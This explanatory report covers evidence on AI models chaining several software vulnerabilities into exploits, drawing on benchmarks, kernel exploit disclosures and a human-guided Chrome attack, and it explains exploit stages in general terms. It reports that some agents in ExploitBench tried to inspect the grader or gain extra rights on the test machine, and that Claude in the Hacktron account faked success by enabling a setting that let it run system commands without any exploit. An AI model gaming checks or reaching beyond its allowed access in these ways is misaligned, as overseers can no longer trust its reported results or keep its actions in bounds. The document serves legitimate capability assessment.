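# Evidence on AI systems chaining several vulnerabilities into a working attack

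## Why attackers combine bugs, and how to read a claim that an AI did it

A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses one or more vulnerabilities to reach a goal, such as running the attacker's own code or reading protected data. An exploit chain uses several vulnerabilities in sequence, each giving the attacker what they need to use the next. Attackers need chains because the makers of operating systems and browsers have been adding layers of defence for decades, and a single bug rarely gets an attacker past all of them.

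Building a chain used to take a skilled specialist days or weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do much of this work alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model combined up to four vulnerabilities. Academic groups and a British government institute have published their own results. Words such as "autonomous" and "success" refer to quite different achievements in these accounts, so readers need some background to tell them apart.

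### A leak and a write

A bug usually gives an attacker a primitive, which is one limited forbidden ability that the attacker uses to build the exploit. Carlini and colleagues note that a single vulnerability often allows only one disallowed action, either reading or writing the memory of the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls every other program), and that neither is much use alone on a fully defended machine. A primitive that reveals something secret is called an information leak, while a write primitive lets the attacker change memory that should be off limits. Attackers usually need both because a defence called address randomisation (ASLR, or KASLR in the kernel) puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory.

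An attacker whose write primitive can change any one value in memory might try to alter the record that sets an account's rights. If the record's location depends on which of 512 equally likely memory layouts is in use, a blind write hits it about 0.2% of the time. A miss usually crashes the machine. If the machine restarts with a fresh layout each time, the attacker needs about 355 tries for an even chance of success. With a leak that reveals the layout, the attacker can hit the record every time. Even if the leak and the write each work only 90% of the time, the pair succeeds 81% of the time.

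Linux places its kernel code at one of 512 positions, spaced two megabytes apart in a one-gigabyte region, which amounts to nine bits of randomness (Song, Zhang and Yan, *Oreo*, 2024). Guessing the position is practically infeasible because wrong guesses so often crash the kernel, according to *AVX Timing Side-Channel Attacks against Address Space Layout Randomization* (2023). *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) reports that a single wrong guess forces a restart. Ordinary programs get 28 bits by default, or about 268 million positions. The weakness of this scheme is that a whole region moves as one block, so one leaked pointer (a stored memory address) reveals the position of everything in it.

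An attacker can also get the leak without using a software bug. Song and colleagues catalogue attacks that recover the kernel's position from processor timing, and cite real exploits that used this method against macOS in 2017 and Linux in 2022. A count of the bugs in a chain can therefore understate what the attacker had to do.

One bug can also be enough where a defence is missing. Mythos Preview gained full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system through one memory-overflow bug. Carlini and colleagues explain that FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel sits in memory, so the model did not need a leaked address to find the code it reused.

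### From a web page to a network

An attacker who gets past address randomisation may still face other barriers. If the attack starts with a malicious web page, the attacker's code then runs inside the renderer, the browser process that draws the page. Chrome's design notes, reproduced in a Stanford lecture, start from the assumption that determined attackers will find a way to take over a renderer. The renderer therefore runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should keep hostile code from damaging the system or reading the user's files, according to Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008). Breaking out of the sandbox into the surrounding system is called a sandbox escape. Most Chrome exploits therefore need at least two bugs, one to run code in the sandboxed process and another to leave it, according to *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* by the security company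 Theori.

The word "sandbox" can mislead because Chrome has more than one. V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, has its own sandbox, which isolates the memory holding a page's JavaScript objects. Code that escapes this sandbox controls roughly one browser tab and is still inside the renderer's sandbox.

Code that has escaped the browser's sandbox typically has the rights of an ordinary account. Moving from there to an account with more rights, such as root, which has full control of a Linux system, is called privilege escalation. The leak-and-write problem recurs here in the operating system's kernel, where Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen working chains by Mythos Preview.

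The last boundary is between the machine and others on its network. Using control of one machine to gain control of another on the same network is called lateral movement, and a sequence of steps across several machines is called an attack path. An attack path extends further than an exploit chain, and it may rely on stolen passwords and misconfigured services and involve hardly any bugs in the narrow sense. Researchers test this kind of attack on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice.

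Skill at chaining bugs inside a single machine does not show skill at attacking a network, or the reverse. Inside a single machine, the hard part is reasoning exactly about memory, and the attacker can often rehearse on a copy of the target until the exploit works. On a network, each step may be routine, but it is hard to choose the next host, remember what earlier steps found and keep going. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The institute cautions that these tasks test specific skills in isolation, and the same model finished a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts.

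Models can rank differently on different targets, even when each target is a single machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 known vulnerabilities to turn into exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, but on the Linux kernel GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and Mythos Preview on 12.

### The arithmetic of long plans

If an attack has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. An agent that is 95% reliable per step completes a 32-step attack 19% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 72% of the time. The chance of completing every step so far falls below half at the 14th step for the first agent and at the 69th for the second. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore look like a sudden leap when people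 count only finished attacks.

Some evidence suggests that agents behave roughly like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analysed data on 170 software, security and machine learning tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the same geometric decline best described 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying near perfect up to a critical length.

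Ord now thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of success against task length cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same apparent decline. The power formula is best treated as a baseline.

It also assumes that the agent gets only one try at each step. Allowing a second and third try changes the result a great deal, and how much depends on what happens when a try fails. The figures below are calculated from probability alone.

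| Ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working on a given try | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| One try at each step | 11% |
| One try at each step, with up to three independent runs of the whole plan | 29% |
| Up to three tries at each step | 92% |
| Up to three tries at each step, but half of all failures go unnoticed or end the attack | 30% |
| Up to three tries at each step, but a step that fails once will always fail | 11% |

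The 92% figure assumes that the agent keeps its progress and repeats only the step that failed, and that the tries are independent. Often they are not. If an agent fails because it does not know a technique, trying again changes little. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The runs were of whole tasks rather than single steps, but the result suggests that retries help less than the simple calculation implies.

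Steps also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An administrator's password found early may make five later steps trivial, and an attacker who is blocked on one route may find another. In the ExploitGym trials, 69 of the 226 break-ins by Mythos Preview used a different bug from the one Wang and colleagues had supplied.

An agent can also fail without noticing. A write to the wrong place may have no visible effect, and an agent that believes it succeeded will base its later steps on a change that never happened. Failures that crash the target or alert a defender also lower the odds of success, because they take away the remaining tries. Both kinds of failure are easy to miss in tests. The AI Security Institute says its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts, which makes retrying less risky there than on a guarded network.

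### Five things to find out about a claim

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on AI security agents and found that the agents are often assessed in ways that can't be compared. Five facts explain much of the difference between headlines about attacks that combine several weaknesses: who found the bugs, how much a human helped, which defences were on, whether success was measured on one attempt or the best of several, and who checked the result.

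Finding a bug and exploiting it are separate skills, and many tests measure only exploitation. ExploitGym, for example, gave the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. When the model searches for the bug itself, it matters whether the bug is a zero-day, unknown to the software's maker, or an N-day, which is public and usually has a patch. A model may have read about an N-day during training, so Carlini and colleagues used zero-days, which it cannot have read about, to measure new ability. N-days are still dangerous in practice because many machines go unpatched.

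Human help ranges from a single opening instruction to guidance at every turn, and two reports of the same exploit can differ only in how much help the model had. An outside security company had already got an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the FreeBSD bug with a person guiding it, while Mythos Preview did it with no one involved after the first request. A model can also get help from its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents. Some scaffolds include an abstraction layer, which takes a high-level instruction from the model, such as "move to this host", and runs the low-level commands needed to carry it out. A success with such a layer is the combined result of the model and the layer, so the fair comparison is with the same model working without it.

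Standard defences greatly reduced the number of successful exploits in one study, but did not stop them all. Wang and colleagues ran their main trials with these protections off, then turned them on and repeated every exploit task that had succeeded. Successes by Mythos Preview fell from 157 to 45, those by GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21, and those by the older GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. The other four models fell from a combined 38 successes to none. Chance probably explains part of the drop, since each task got a single attempt and some successes would have failed on a second run anyway, but it can hardly explain most of it.

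A success rate can be per-attempt, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, or any-of-*n*, meaning the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so both numbers can describe the same agent. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per task. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark of V8 bugs that credits a model with its best result in three attempts. Which number matters depends on the attack. Someone searching for bugs in private can discard any number of failed attempts but still pays for them. The run in which Mythos Preview found an old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Someone using an exploit against a live target may get only one attempt, as Cheng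 and colleagues point out, and then the per-attempt rate is the relevant one.

Much of the checking is automated. ExploitBench replays an exploit across several randomised memory layouts, so that one relying on a lucky fixed address fails. ExploitGym hides a freshly generated secret that an agent can reach only by breaking in, then uses AI judges to decide whether the agent used the intended bug. Human experts audited 58 of those judgements. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the experts' verdicts on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56, with both errors in the agent's favour. Anthropic's own runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 used only the Claude-based judge.

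Outsiders have less evidence to check when the bugs are still secret. In April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were unpatched, and the company withheld the details. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it promised to release later. Once a document is released, readers can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it when the hash was published, but they can't test the exploit before then.

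## Turning given bugs into code execution in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Chrome

Tests built on patched bugs avoid much of this secrecy because researchers can publish the bugs and the results. Researchers can also give the model the bug, so that they measure exploitation separately from bug finding. JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run the code in web pages, suit these tests well. Exploits against them pass through recognisable stages, so researchers can see where a model gets stuck.

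### The Firefox 147 test

While Anthropic was working with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found bugs in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the bugs than at finding them, and produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it achieved register control, the ability to set the values in the small slots that hold whatever the processor is working on. An attacker with register control has corrupted the program in a useful way but can't yet run their own code.

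Anthropic has since made the experiment a standard test, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gets 50 categories of crash, along with the crashes that Opus 4.6 found, and makes five attempts from each category, or 250 in all. To succeed, it has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript cannot do by itself. The category is only a starting point, and the model is expected to look through the available crashes, work out which ones give it a usable primitive and pick one to develop.

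The target is the engine's test shell, set up to imitate the Firefox process that handles web pages. The shell lacks the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence, so none of these exploits would be enough on its own against the full browser.

Most of the 181 successes also relied on the same two bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, a web summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the share of attempts that produced a working exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. The share that reached at least register control barely changed, going from 84.0% to 85.2%. Mythos Preview could therefore usually make progress with the remaining bugs but rarely turn them into a working exploit. In total, it used four different bugs to reach code execution and Opus 4.6 used one, a much smaller gap than the 181 to two in successful attempts. The gap in attempts still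 matters, because an attacker with many crashes needs only one good bug and benefits from a model that reliably picks it out.

The results for later models show that the final step, from register control to running code, separates them most.

| Model | Attempts reaching at least register control | Attempts producing a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
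| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | at least 98.0% | 98.0% |

Opus 5 got register control slightly more often than Mythos Preview, but it turned only 60% of those attempts into working exploits, compared with 86% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of its 250 attempts, so the test can hardly measure any further improvement. The figures for the newer models cover the full set of bugs, so they do not show whether those models have become better at the harder ones.

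### The stages of an attack on V8

The Firefox test records only one stage between failure and success, while *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures progress in much finer detail. It uses 41 patched bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and checks separately for 16 capabilities that an attacker might gain from each. The tasks resemble work that professionals do for money, since Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit of this kind against the version of V8 then in use, even if the bug is already public.

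The agent gets a short description of the bug, the patch that fixes it and V8's source code from before the fix. It can use debugging tools and rebuild the engine freely, but it does not get a working attack. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Address randomisation and the V8 sandbox are on. The target is again the engine's shell rather than the full browser.

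The 16 capabilities fall into five stages:

- **Reaching the bug (two capabilities).** The agent's input has to run the function and the lines that the patch changed. This is mostly a matter of reading the patch.
- **Triggering it (three).** The input has to make the vulnerable engine misbehave in a way that the fixed engine does not, for example by crashing.
- **Building primitives inside the V8 sandbox (four).** The agent has to find where an object lies, pass off data of its choice as an object, and read and write memory within the sandbox. Locations here are offsets from the start of the sandbox, so the agent can do all this without knowing where the sandbox itself lies in memory.
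- **Getting outside the V8 sandbox (five).** The agent has to leak the locations of the program, a standard system library and the stack (a region of working memory), and to read and write anywhere in the process. Address randomisation becomes an obstacle at this stage.
- **Taking control (two).** The agent has to send the processor to an address that it could not have known in advance, and then run code of its own.

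The grader tests a read primitive by hiding a random value in memory and requiring the agent's code to retrieve it. The code must pass each such check in three different memory layouts. Lee and Brumley audited 615 attempts and found 429 submissions with a fixed memory address, none of which earned credit. Some agents also tried to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine, but access controls stopped them.

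An agent keeps credit for a capability even if its later submissions lack it. The agent can therefore develop the parts of an exploit one at a time, as a human would, but an intermediate score may reflect parts that it never managed to combine. Only the final capability, running the agent's own code, requires a complete exploit.

### Where the models stopped

For each stage, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model showed at least one of that stage's capabilities in any of three attempts. It lists the last stage's two capabilities separately. The models worked without reminders or their makers' own software.

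| Model | Reached the bug | Triggered it | Primitives inside the V8 sandbox | Got outside the V8 sandbox | Redirected the processor | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
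| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. In Anthropic's account of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues write that all the models could reach or trigger the bugs, but that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on primitives inside the V8 sandbox. However, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 triggered only five or six of the bugs, though they reached nearly all of them.

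The V8 sandbox stopped nearly all the models that built primitives. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 built primitives inside it in 51 model-bug pairs and escaped it in two. ExploitGym's main trials ran with this sandbox off, and Lee and Brumley estimate that a V8 success in those trials is roughly equivalent to building primitives inside the sandbox on their own scale. This may help explain why GPT-5.5 looks much closer to Mythos Preview in ExploitGym than in Lee and Brumley's results.

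Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such barrier, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it got outside the sandbox. It had built primitives inside the sandbox on 35 bugs, so it failed to get out on 14 of them, or 40%. It failed on four bugs between reaching and triggering, two between triggering and building primitives, and three between getting outside and running code. The V8 sandbox was therefore the main obstacle for the strongest model too, though a much weaker one than for the other models.

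The weaker models' results depended heavily on the type of bug. They did best on type confusions, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, in the part of V8 that handles WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Lee and Brumley think these bugs are easier because the relevant code is small and the route from the bug to a primitive is short. Bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, require the agent to work out how several rounds of optimisation interact and when each one happens. These bugs also rarely cause a crash, because they make the compiler produce incorrect code instead of failing itself. Mythos Preview achieved code execution with both kinds of bug, which suggests that the type of bug makes less difference for a model that can reliably build the later primitives.

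### More turns, reminders and better software

A model might also fail because it runs out of turns or gives up too early. Lee and Brumley doubt that this explains the weaker models' results, because those models' attempts stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. Their argument is less convincing for Mythos Preview. The attempts that escaped the V8 sandbox first did so at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so some escaped close to the limit of 300. The averages for Mythos Preview also do not fit Lee and Brumley's claim that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. It took 63 turns to reach the bug and 139 to build a primitive inside the sandbox.

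In a second set of trials, the software reminded the model to submit what it had, to wrap up as the limit approached, or to continue if it stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but got outside on one instead of two. Mythos Preview got outside on 27 bugs instead of 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of bugs with primitives inside the sandbox fell from 16 to eight. Failures in the connection to the model roughly tripled during those trials and ended some attempts early, so the reminders may not account for the whole drop.

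GPT-5.5 did slightly better in Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as coding agents. It ran its own code on one bug, for $17.80, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. It had already gained every other capability on that bug under the plain set-up, so Codex helped only with the last step. The benchmark's public leaderboard later listed GPT-5.5 with two bugs. Codex closed very little of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which reached 21 bugs when Cheng and colleagues combined its attempts with and without reminders.

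Those totals count a bug if any attempt succeeded. Among the 18 bugs on which Mythos Preview ran its own code without reminders, the median was two successes in three attempts. If that is typical, its per-attempt rate over all 41 bugs was about 30%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. Half of the 410 attempts used a prompt to keep trying. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of 16 capabilities without that prompt and 12.61 with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives leaderboard averages of 9.55 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview.

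Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. The public version, Fable 5.1, has filters meant to block this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may also have learned about the bugs in training, because its knowledge extends to June 2026, a month after Lee and Brumley published. They acknowledge that public write-ups of the bugs exist and that they cannot rule out memorisation. Rearranging memory makes a copied address useless, but a model could still reuse a method from its training data.

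One of Mythos Preview's exploits seems to go beyond what was public. Known exploits for that bug worked only some of the time, while the model's version worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he had discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The benchmark does not test whether an exploit works on a slightly different version of the engine, nor does it turn the exploit into something an attacker could deploy.

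Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid the difference until harder tests such as ExploitBench appeared.

### A human guiding Claude Opus

A person can sometimes help a model get past the point where it would stop on its own. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes how a researcher guided Claude, mostly Opus 4.6, to a working attack on an outdated version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. The account is Hacktron's own, and the company has a commercial interest in readers taking the threat seriously because it sells a service that reviews code for vulnerabilities. The account describes one success and gives no success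 rate.

The researcher modeled the target on the chat application Discord, which is built on a bundled copy of Chrome's engine. That copy was then at version 138, nine major versions behind. Discord's main window also ran without the process sandbox, so two bugs were enough, one to corrupt memory inside the V8 sandbox and another to escape it. Other applications on the researcher's computer had the process sandbox on and would have required a third bug. The technical notes describe the attack running on a test copy of Chrome 138 with the process sandbox off. It opened the calculator, the usual harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. To use the attack against Discord's users, an attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver it.

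The work took a week and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. It used 2.33 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process, which cost $2,283. Claude used most of the tokens choosing a bug. Over 22 sessions, it tried 27 approaches that failed, and it failed to exploit a bug that the researcher already knew how to exploit. The researcher eventually directed it to a bug that looked workable from Claude's own exploration, although Claude had not recognised it as the easier option. No public exploit existed for that bug. Working from the patch, Claude took about a day to build a way to read and write memory inside the V8 sandbox.

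The researcher then supplied the second bug, a publicly disclosed way out of the V8 sandbox, and told Claude to combine the two. This sandbox escape was based on a technique that Lee, the first author of ExploitBench, had reported. The researcher therefore helped Claude at the point where most models stopped in ExploitBench. Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, never got outside the V8 sandbox in ExploitBench when it was given a single bug and no reminders.

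Hacktron's account suggests that the human's role required more expertise than its label of "purely operational" implies. Hacktron says the researcher never explained V8 or taught Claude any exploitation techniques. But the researcher chose both bugs, and had to notice when Claude was repeating itself and end sessions that were making no progress. Claude often guessed how memory was laid out, and the researcher kept making it check with a debugger. In long conversations, Claude lost track of which approaches had failed and tried them again. Scaffolds that divide exploitation into stages are meant to address this weakness. When Claude got stuck on something the researcher didn't understand either, the researcher had to stop and learn it before giving specific directions.

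Claude also cheated at one point by turning on a setting that lets code in the application's window run system commands, then using it to open the calculator without exploiting anything. Someone checking only whether the calculator opened could have counted this as a success.

Hacktron argues that such an attack is already profitable. It estimates the total cost at about $6,300, made up of $4,000 for the researcher's time and the rest for tokens, and compares this with Google's $10,000 reward. But that reward is for exploits against the latest version of V8, so an attack on version 138 would not have qualified. Discord had paid the company $5,000 for an earlier report, less than the estimated cost of this one. The comparison also leaves out the risk of failure. Someone who started with a different bug, or had less experience of when to abandon one, could spend as much and end up with nothing.

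## Claude Mythos Preview and multi-bug attacks on the Linux kernel

Hacktron's researcher chose both bugs for Claude and told it to combine them. In Anthropic's work on the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had to find the bugs and work out how to combine them on its own. The goal was local privilege escalation, from an ordinary account on the machine to root.

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen working exploits of this kind, which combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities. They ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, inside an isolated container with the source code, and prompted it with little more than a request to find a security vulnerability. To spread the search, they gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. The exploits show that the model can chain vulnerabilities, but not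 how often it succeeds, because the researchers do not say how many attempts failed.

### How three bugs lead to root

Carlini and colleagues outline one of the chains. One bug revealed where the kernel was located in memory, which defeated address randomisation. Another let the exploit read a data structure whose contents it needed. A third allowed a write to memory that the kernel had already freed. To give that write a useful target, the exploit made the kernel create many copies of an object until one occupied the freed memory. The write then changed that object to give the user root privileges.

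Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux*, published in August 2026, describes a chain that closely resembles this outline. It combines two information leaks with a write to freed memory. One leak reveals the position of the kernel and of the record that holds the account's rights. The other reveals where the attacker's prepared data sits in kernel memory. The write depends on a race, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap at the right moment. The attacker can choose where the write lands but not its value, so the exploit targets a record where many different values would help and repeats the write until one does. The exploit reached root in about 20 seconds.

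Nicholas Carlini, who reported the bugs to the kernel's developers, called the exploit fairly reliable but gave no success rate. He demonstrated it on a kernel he had compiled himself with one optional feature switched on, so it might not work on every Linux distribution. Fixing the first leak would stop this version of the attack, but he noted that an attacker could replace that leak with any other way of defeating address randomisation.

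Anthropic does not say that this is the chain from the April post. The two differ slightly, since the second leak gives a location, while the second bug in the outline gave the contents of a structure.

### One hundred known bugs

Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 N-days, known memory-corruption vulnerabilities filed against the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025, and asked it to pick out the ones that might be exploitable. It picked 40. They then asked it to write a privilege escalation exploit for each one, and allowed it to use other bugs if one was not enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the initial prompt.

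That means at least 21 exploits, or about a fifth of the original list. Carlini and colleagues do not give the exact number, say how many of the exploits needed more than one bug, or report whether anyone tried the 60 bugs the model had rejected. The model had only 12 successes on the Linux kernel in ExploitGym, but under stricter conditions. Cheng and colleagues explain that ExploitGym gave agents two hours per task and counted a success only if the agent used the intended bug. In Anthropic's test, the model chose its own targets, could combine bugs and had more time.

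The April post describes two of these exploits in detail. One starts from a bug that can change single bits of memory beyond the end of a small buffer. The automated tool that found the bug had classified it as a faulty read. Mythos Preview arranged memory so that one of its buffers was likely to sit beside a table of memory permissions. It couldn't see in kernel memory which buffer was in the right place, so it used the bug to find out. It then changed one bit to make a protected file writable, and used that file to become root. This took half a day and cost under $1,000.

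The other exploit chains two bugs. The first can only read one byte from a freed network buffer, but the model turned it into a way to read kernel memory one byte at a time. A Linux defence blocks such reads from most sensitive objects, so the model worked out which regions were still readable and found what it needed there, including the kernel's position and the location of its own prepared data. It then used a second known bug to make the kernel act on that data and grant root rights. This took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

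Both exploits require a network-administration privilege that most hardened machines do not give ordinary users. This seems to conflict with the post's statement that all the exploits it discusses ran on fully hardened systems. Carlini and colleagues say they had zero-day exploits of similar complexity that needed no special privileges, and the three-bug chain published in August is one example. They also expect recompiling the kernel with different settings would break the two N-day exploits, so an attacker would have to adapt them to each target.

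Memorisation may account for some of these successes. When Anthropic asked the model to exploit a set of known Linux vulnerabilities, the model referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues accept that prior knowledge could have helped, but doubt that it explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days. The zero-day exploits are good evidence that the model can work without a walkthrough, but they do not show how many of the successes in this test relied on one. Carlini and colleagues do not give a separate result for bugs with no public exploit.

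Anthropic's later disclosures lend their argument some support. The August chain depends on a bug that entered the kernel in July 2025 and that kernel developers fixed only after Anthropic reported it, so there was probably no published walkthrough of it. However, Carlini and colleagues say that the model's exploits use well-understood techniques, and that what's new is the bugs and how the model combines them. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either.

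### Where the model failed

Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger from another machine. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux* describes one in the kernel's built-in file-sharing server. But after several thousand scans of the kernel's code, the model had not turned any of the remotely triggerable bugs into a working exploit, so an attacker using its results would first need some other way to run programs on the target machine.

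Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layers of defence, but do not say which layer stopped the model. The attacker's position probably matters as much as any single defence. The local exploits ran as programs on the target, where they could arrange kernel memory, watch for errors and keep trying until the timing was right. A remote attacker has far less control over memory and sees much less of what happens.

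The model also failed to produce a working exploit for a bug in a virtual machine monitor, the program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart on shared hardware. The bug let a malicious customer's system write to the monitor's memory. The monitor was written in a language designed to prevent such errors, but any program that controls hardware needs some code without that protection. An attacker could easily use the bug to crash the host, and Carlini and colleagues thought it might also serve as part of a chain of exploits.

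They did not name the monitor, but it may be Firecracker, an open-source one from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, and the US government's vulnerability database received the record of that bug on 7 April, the day the post appeared. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom kernel in the customer's system. The faulty component is also off by default, and AWS says the flaw affects none of its services. If this is the same bug, the model may have failed because the bug is hard for anyone to exploit.

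Notebookcheck reports that Mythos missed a flaw that lets an ordinary Linux user take full control of the system. The model had reviewed the code and found a related flaw there, but a researcher, Jaeyoung Chung, found this one. Both this flaw and the write in Anthropic's August chain are in epoll, the part of the kernel that lets programs monitor many files and connections at once.

### FreeBSD and OpenBSD

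Mythos Preview's remote attack failed against Linux but succeeded against FreeBSD, where the model found and exploited a 17-year-old bug in the code behind NFS, a file-sharing service. The run took several hours and covered hundreds of files. FreeBSD lacked two defences against the attack. It left its kernel at a fixed position in memory, and it used a weaker setting for the compiler check that detects an overflow before the damage takes effect, so the check skipped the faulty function.

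The exploit also had to supply an identifier, based partly on the machine's host number and the time it started, or the server would ignore its requests. If the server runs NFS version 4, anyone can get enough information from it to work out both values without logging in. The exploit therefore still combined a leak with a write, although the leak was normal server behaviour rather than a bug. The attack also needed about five times as much space as the overflow provided, so the model spread it over six requests.

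The April post says the bug lets anyone on the internet take over a machine running NFS. Carlini's original report, which Anthropic later published as *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, describes a narrower set of targets. The server must have loaded a non-standard module that handles secure logins. If it does not run NFS version 4, a remote attacker also has to guess a host number with about 4.3 billion possible values. In Carlini's test procedure, the tester reads the host number and start time off the server and passes them to the exploit. A separate program obtains them remotely, so the procedure checks the main parts of the attack but does not run them together as a single attack.

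FreeBSD (2026) announced fixes for all supported versions on 26 March and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". It is inconsistent about who can carry out the attack, saying first that a client can trigger the overflow without authenticating and then that an "authenticated user" can run code in the kernel. Carlini reports that his exploit needed no account on the server, which supports the first statement.

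In OpenBSD, the model combined two flaws that are harmless separately. Both are in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP lets a receiver report which pieces of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The first flaw is that OpenBSD does not check where a reported range begins, which normally makes no difference. The second is that it mishandles a report that removes the last gap and adds a new one at the same time. No valid report can do both, because its starting point would have to be below one limit and above another. But the missing check lets an attacker supply a starting point so far out of range that the comparison overflows and treats both conditions as true. The kernel then writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes.

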